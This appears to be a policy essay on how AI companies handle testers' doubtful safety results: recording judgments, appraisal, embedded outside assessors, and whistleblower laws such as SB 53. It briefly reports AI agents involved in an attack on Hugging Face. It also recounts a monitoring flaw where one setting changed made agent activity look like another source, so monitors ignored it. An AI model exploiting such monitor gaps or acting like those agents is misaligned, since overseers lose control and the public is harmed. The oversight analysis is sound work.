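Forensic science has tried limiting what examiners know before they judge evidence. In 2004 the FBI wrongly arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its examiners had matched his fingerprint to one found after the train bombings in Madrid. The examiners who checked the match knew what the first examiner had concluded. The FBI later told its examiners to record the features of a print from a crime scene before they looked at a suspect's. For some cases, it also introduced checks by examiners who didn't know the first examiner's conclusion.

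Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) showed that what experts are told can change how they read the same evidence. They gave five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that each had judged to be a match years earlier, and told them it was the pair from the Mayfield case. Three now said that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and only one stood by the earlier verdict. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens.

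For the hacking test, the record might read: "The score was nine of 20, and three of the failures are doubtful. I think there is a 15 per cent chance that the model is above the threshold. A rerun with the answer format repaired would change my mind." The tester would date and file this record before discussing the result. Her superior would add his own estimate beneath hers instead of replacing it. If he thought the chance was 2 per cent, whoever decides would see both numbers and could ask why they differed.

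A company can also use numerical probabilities to find out whose judgment is reliable. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 probability forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them well calibrated and, if anything, a little too cautious. They could compare the forecasts with what happened, but an AI company would often have to use a substitute, such as the result of a much longer test by an independent team on a sample of models.

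The same record can keep caveats from being lost as results move up the hierarchy. If it includes a field for the tester's own words that nobody above her can edit, those words will reach the chief executive, although he may not read them. OpenAI's Capabilities Report can include such caveats, but the company's published rules do not require them to reach the final decision-maker in the tester's words.

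When records are permanent, a tester who knows that investigators may one day read her caveats may add them to everything. Suppose that 10 of 100 results are doubtful, and she flags all 10 and, to protect herself, 60 per cent of the clean ones. Her superiors then receive 64 flagged results, of which only 16 per cent are doubtful, and will soon stop reading the flags. Requiring her to attach a probability to each caveat reduces the problem, because she would have to put a low number next to a routine one. Company lawyers may dislike this practice, since a record that the company ignored a 15 per cent estimate would be awkward in court.

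### Appraisal after a false alarm

The tester's superiors can undo the effect of these rules by marking her down in her appraisal for a reasonable false alarm, as the audit seniors did in the experiments by Brazel and colleagues.

One remedy is to hide the outcome from the person who appraises the tester's decision. The appraiser would read what the tester knew at the time, what she did and how clearly she stated her doubts, and give a mark before learning whether the model was safe. The appraiser would also have to review cases where the tester didn't escalate, or silence would remain the tester's safest choice. This can work only if the appraiser comes from another team, since the tester's own superior will know the outcome. None of those experiments tried this remedy.

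Aviation offers some evidence that removing penalties increases reporting. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year under the law. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase wasn't due to the protection alone. And the controllers were mostly reporting their own errors and near misses, which is different from warning about a colleague's product.

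A company might instead pay testers for accurate probabilities, using a scoring rule under which a tester does best on average by reporting her true estimate. A common rule penalises her by the square of her error. If she puts the chance of danger at 3 per cent and reports that, her expected penalty is 0.0291. If she reports zero to please her superior, it is 0.03. The difference is so small that even mild pressure would outweigh it. A logarithmic rule gives her a stronger reason to be honest because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Her expected penalty is 0.135 if she reports 3 per cent and 0.208 if she reports 0.1 per cent. Like any bonus for accuracy, these rules work only when someone later establishes whether the danger was real.

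The simplest change may be to treat not escalating a result as a decision. If a superior regularly asks which results a tester chose not to escalate, and why, the tester has to defend those choices as well as her escalations, and a false alarm no longer looks like the only mistake she could have made.

| Failure | Design | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prove that the model is dangerous, so work continues | Precautionary default | Moderate: two companies have acted on one, by their own account, but nobody has compared them with companies that lack one |
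| Staff can't explain an alarm and let the activity run | Stop authority with a time limit | Weak: OpenAI's rule is new and has no published results |
| Everyone who handles a finding wants the launch | Separate risk function and internal audit | Mixed: better audit goes with less misconduct, but one experiment found lower risk estimates in reports to the board |
| A superior overrules the tester and nobody else hears of it | Dissent channel | Moderate for creating a record, weak for changing decisions |
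| Managers punish the people who certify safety | Outside control of appointment, pay and dismissal | Mixed: Boeing's reforms reduced the opportunities for retaliation but left pay exposed |
| The tester adopts her superior's reading | Recording her judgment first | Good for the existence of the problem, moderate for the remedy, untested in AI companies |
| Caveats disappear on the way up | A field in the tester's words that nobody can edit | Weak: it follows from how caveats get lost, but has no direct test |
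| False alarms damage careers | Appraisal without knowledge of the outcome | Good for the existence of the penalty, weak for the remedy |

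## Where can a tester turn when superiors do not act?

Suppose the tester with nine successes in 20 has reported her three doubtful failures, and her superiors want to launch anyway. Before she bypasses them, she needs to know whether anyone read the logs and disagreed with her. If a careful review cleared the model, that is a reason to lower her estimate of the danger. If nobody read her report, she has no such reason and still needs someone to read it.

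A tester could turn to a committee of the board, an outside evaluator who works inside the company, a government body or the public. The further down this list she goes, the less her audience knows about the model and the more she risks by speaking.

### The board

Directors can overrule the executives who want the launch, but a junior tester is unlikely to know any directors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives some testers a way to reach them. The Act applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must give their safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act.

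The company must send whoever used the channel a monthly update on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with any officer or director it accuses. If the company does only what the law requires, a report made on a random day will take about six and a half weeks, on average, to reach a director, and the model may be on sale by then. Anonymity also protects a tester less if she is the only person who ran the test.

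### Outside evaluators with a desk in the building

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside evaluators have mostly tested models remotely before release, so they couldn't see how a company monitors its own AI agents or how its staff respond to alerts. An assessor on site can read the logs, sit in on the meeting where managers discuss them, and compare both with the written report. Other industries already have assessors on site. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

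In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI company, at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues count METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, conducted with the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, as the second. METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

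| Assessment | People | Time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | 1 | Three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own agents | METR's later report left out some context without marking every omission |
| Hugging Face attack, July to August 2026 | 3 | Six days on site, over three visits | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but not the model itself | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms of the work |
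| OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | 2 | Three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad public summary, with no right to disclose redactions |

METR's one assessor at Anthropic found that changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from another source, so the monitors ignored it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. Another bug had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of hearing about it.

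Evaluators who state their doubts can get more time and fuller data if the company responds, as happened in the investigation of the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. In their first report, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back to resolve those questions. In their second report, they warned that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI let them return again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

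By standard policy, METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI received a private report with more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and allowed 30 in the public version. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### Where an assessor can take a finding

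An assessor whose finding the company ignores is in much the same position as a tester whose superiors do not act. Charnock and colleagues describe four possible arrangements. One is to have no formal procedure, as seems to have been the case in METR's pilot at Anthropic. Companies will accept this arrangement most readily, but it leaves the assessor with no recourse if they do nothing.

A company could instead name a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must review every finding and oversee the response. This makes one person answerable, but that person may play down a finding that would delay a launch, or lack the standing to get anyone to act on it. A third arrangement lets assessors take the matter to the board or another oversight body. A fourth lets them take a largely unredacted report to a government body in exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat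 to safety.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies direct concerns first to a named senior employee and send "serious or unresolved concerns" to the board. They also want a route to government, but expect it to be hard to establish while companies can decline to host assessors. They would protect individual whistleblowing assessors from retaliation by the developer or their own employer.

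They don't examine how serious a concern must be before it goes to the board. That threshold could determine whether ambiguous results get there. If only serious findings go to the board, three doubtful failures will probably stop with the senior employee, since nobody can yet say that they are serious. "Unresolved" is a more useful word for the tester than "serious", because it covers a result that nobody has explained. An assessor who leaves after three weeks may also not find out whether the company acted until the next visit. This is one reason to prefer a permanent presence, which Charnock and colleagues recommend along with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

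### Promises and practice

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators continuously. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR, an outside AI evaluator, employee-level access. Six METR employees had company laptops, office space and much the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what they cover, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. No other group had this level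 of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that was reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needed permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

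By December Anthropic had kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had signed agreements for something narrower than Altman had described. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time.

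Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for outside assessors differ most in how freely a tester with doubts can talk to them. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The article also quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

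Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The confirmation requirement should keep rumours out of Apollo's reports, but a tester can't rely on this route if she wants to discuss three doubtful failures without her superiors knowing.

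### Why outside evaluators feel pressure too

An outside evaluator does not report to anyone at the developer, but needs its goodwill to be invited back. METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. During the OpenAI investigation, it knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its main conclusions.

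This pressure can affect even an evaluator who cares only about safety. As an invented example, suppose that stating a doubtful finding bluntly would prevent 20 units of harm on average, but would cut the chance of a return visit from 90 to 70 per cent. If future visits would prevent 150 units of harm, the lower chance of returning means 30 fewer units prevented, which outweighs the 20 gained, so the evaluator softens the finding. A contract that guaranteed the next visit whatever the findings would remove this reason to hold back, so it helps to agree on access for years rather than for one report.

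METR's record suggests that the pressure is not overwhelming. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. One case can't show how companies usually respond to criticism, and a smaller group with less of a reputation might have fared worse.

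Developers have other ways to influence evaluators. They choose who evaluates them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to the Reuters report. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends and for any additional access. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though such a model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

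However, under the new terms, Transluce will publish a record of what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest further safeguards from banking and auditing, such as disclosing conflicts of interest and requiring assessors to wait before joining a company they have assessed. They admit that strict rules would be hard to apply because so few people are qualified to do the work.

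### What the law protects

If the board and the assessors can't or won't help, the tester can approach a government body. Whether she can do so safely depends on where she works and what she reports.

| Law | Who it covers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the Act |
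| Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act (European Union) | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Reports of actual or likely breaches, including reasonable suspicions |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | A yearly independent audit of compliance with the law's safety requirements |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill, as introduced) | Employees and contractors | Reports of legal violations, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

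The hypothetical tester believes there is a 15 per cent chance that the model exceeds the hacking threshold. She can't prove that it is dangerous, and she doesn't know whether anyone has broken a law. Her superiors removed the three doubtful failures from the final report.

Under SB 53 the tester probably counts as a covered employee because her job is to assess such risks, though a contractor doing the same work would not. She doesn't need proof, but she must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of an incident, such as an AI-driven cyberattack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A 15 per cent chance that a model has crossed a company's own threshold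 may not be enough, because a model could cross it and still be far from causing such an incident.

She has a better argument if the company publishes the result. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework. If the company announces that the model is below the threshold and leaves out doubts it knew about, she may have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the Act. The Act makes an exception for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which executives could invoke. That defense might clear the company, but it would not necessarily show that her belief was unreasonable.

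SB 53's protection also depends on whom she tells. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over her, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't cover reports to an embedded assessor or a journalist. If she proves that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This would help her if the company claimed to have had another reason.

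In Europe, the AI Act extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The Directive allows for more uncertainty in the evidence. It covers reasonable suspicions, and it protects a tester whose report turns out to be wrong if she had reasonable grounds to believe it was true when she made it. However, her suspicion must concern a breach of the law, and a doubtful score isn't one. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce their systemic risks, so she might reasonably suspect a breach if her superiors had deliberately left out evidence that the assessment needed. The protection works through each member state's law, and a tester in San Francisco can't assume that it covers her, even if her company sells the model in Europe.

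The Illinois audit could also help her. Charnock and colleagues describe the law as requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor might compare her test logs with the final report and ask why three failures are missing. But an audit clause doesn't in itself protect her if she approaches the auditor, and the auditor may arrive months after the launch.

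Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and a failure to respond to danger even where no law had been broken. But it also requires the danger to be "substantial and specific", so the tester would face much the same difficulty as under SB 53. The bill can protect her only if Congress has passed it, which she would need to check before relying on it.

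Under all these laws, the tester has a stronger case if she reports what happened to the evidence than if she reports that the model is dangerous, because she can show that the published report omitted three doubtful failures included in hers. A legislature could close much of the gap in these laws by protecting good-faith reports that a company's safety claim omits a known and material doubt, whether or not the model proves dangerous.

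### Going public, and the case against it

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn". They wanted a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. They accepted that staff should use this process first once it existed, but wanted them to be free to go public until then. SB 53 does not protect staff who go to the press. The European Directive does, but mainly when earlier reports did not lead to appropriate action in time, or when the danger is imminent or obvious.

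There are good reasons for such conditions. Hacking logs may contain working attacks, and a description of a gap in a company's monitoring could help someone exploit it. Weak claims are also hard to withdraw once newspapers have printed them. Suppose, as before, that a missed hazard causes a loss of 1,000. A confidential report to a government body causes a loss of 10 and prevents half the harm, while public disclosure causes a loss of 50 and prevents 80 per cent of it. If neither route blocks any safe models, the confidential report is worth making when the probability that the model is unsafe is above 2 per cent, and public disclosure is the better choice above about 13 per cent.

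A tester may start with an estimate of 15 per cent that a model is unsafe. If a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones has read her logs and cleared the model, her estimate should be about 4 per cent. That justifies a confidential report but not a call to a newspaper. If nobody has read the logs, her estimate should stay at 15 per cent, and secrecy becomes harder to defend.

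Companies also worry about trade secrets, because an outside evaluator could take what she learns to a rival. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can keep the work on their own devices and make evaluators wait before joining a competitor. An evaluator under such rules may pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately. A company can also redact a method but keep the finding that depends on it, provided the evaluator is allowed to say whether the redaction matters.

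The objection that outside scrutiny makes people inside less candid is harder to answer. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that staff may censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive discussions out of their reach. Lawyers have reason to encourage this, since a federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An executive who reads about that lawsuit may prefer to hear about doubtful results in conversation, which would leave testers without the written record they most need.

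Assessors could limit this loss of candour by keeping their sources confidential. They could report a pattern, such as caveats that are regularly lost between two levels of management, without naming the people who told them. Companies that volunteer for scrutiny would still risk embarrassment and lawsuits that more secretive rivals avoid, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Requiring every large developer to host assessors would remove that disadvantage and make it harder for a company to end an assessment because it disliked the findings.
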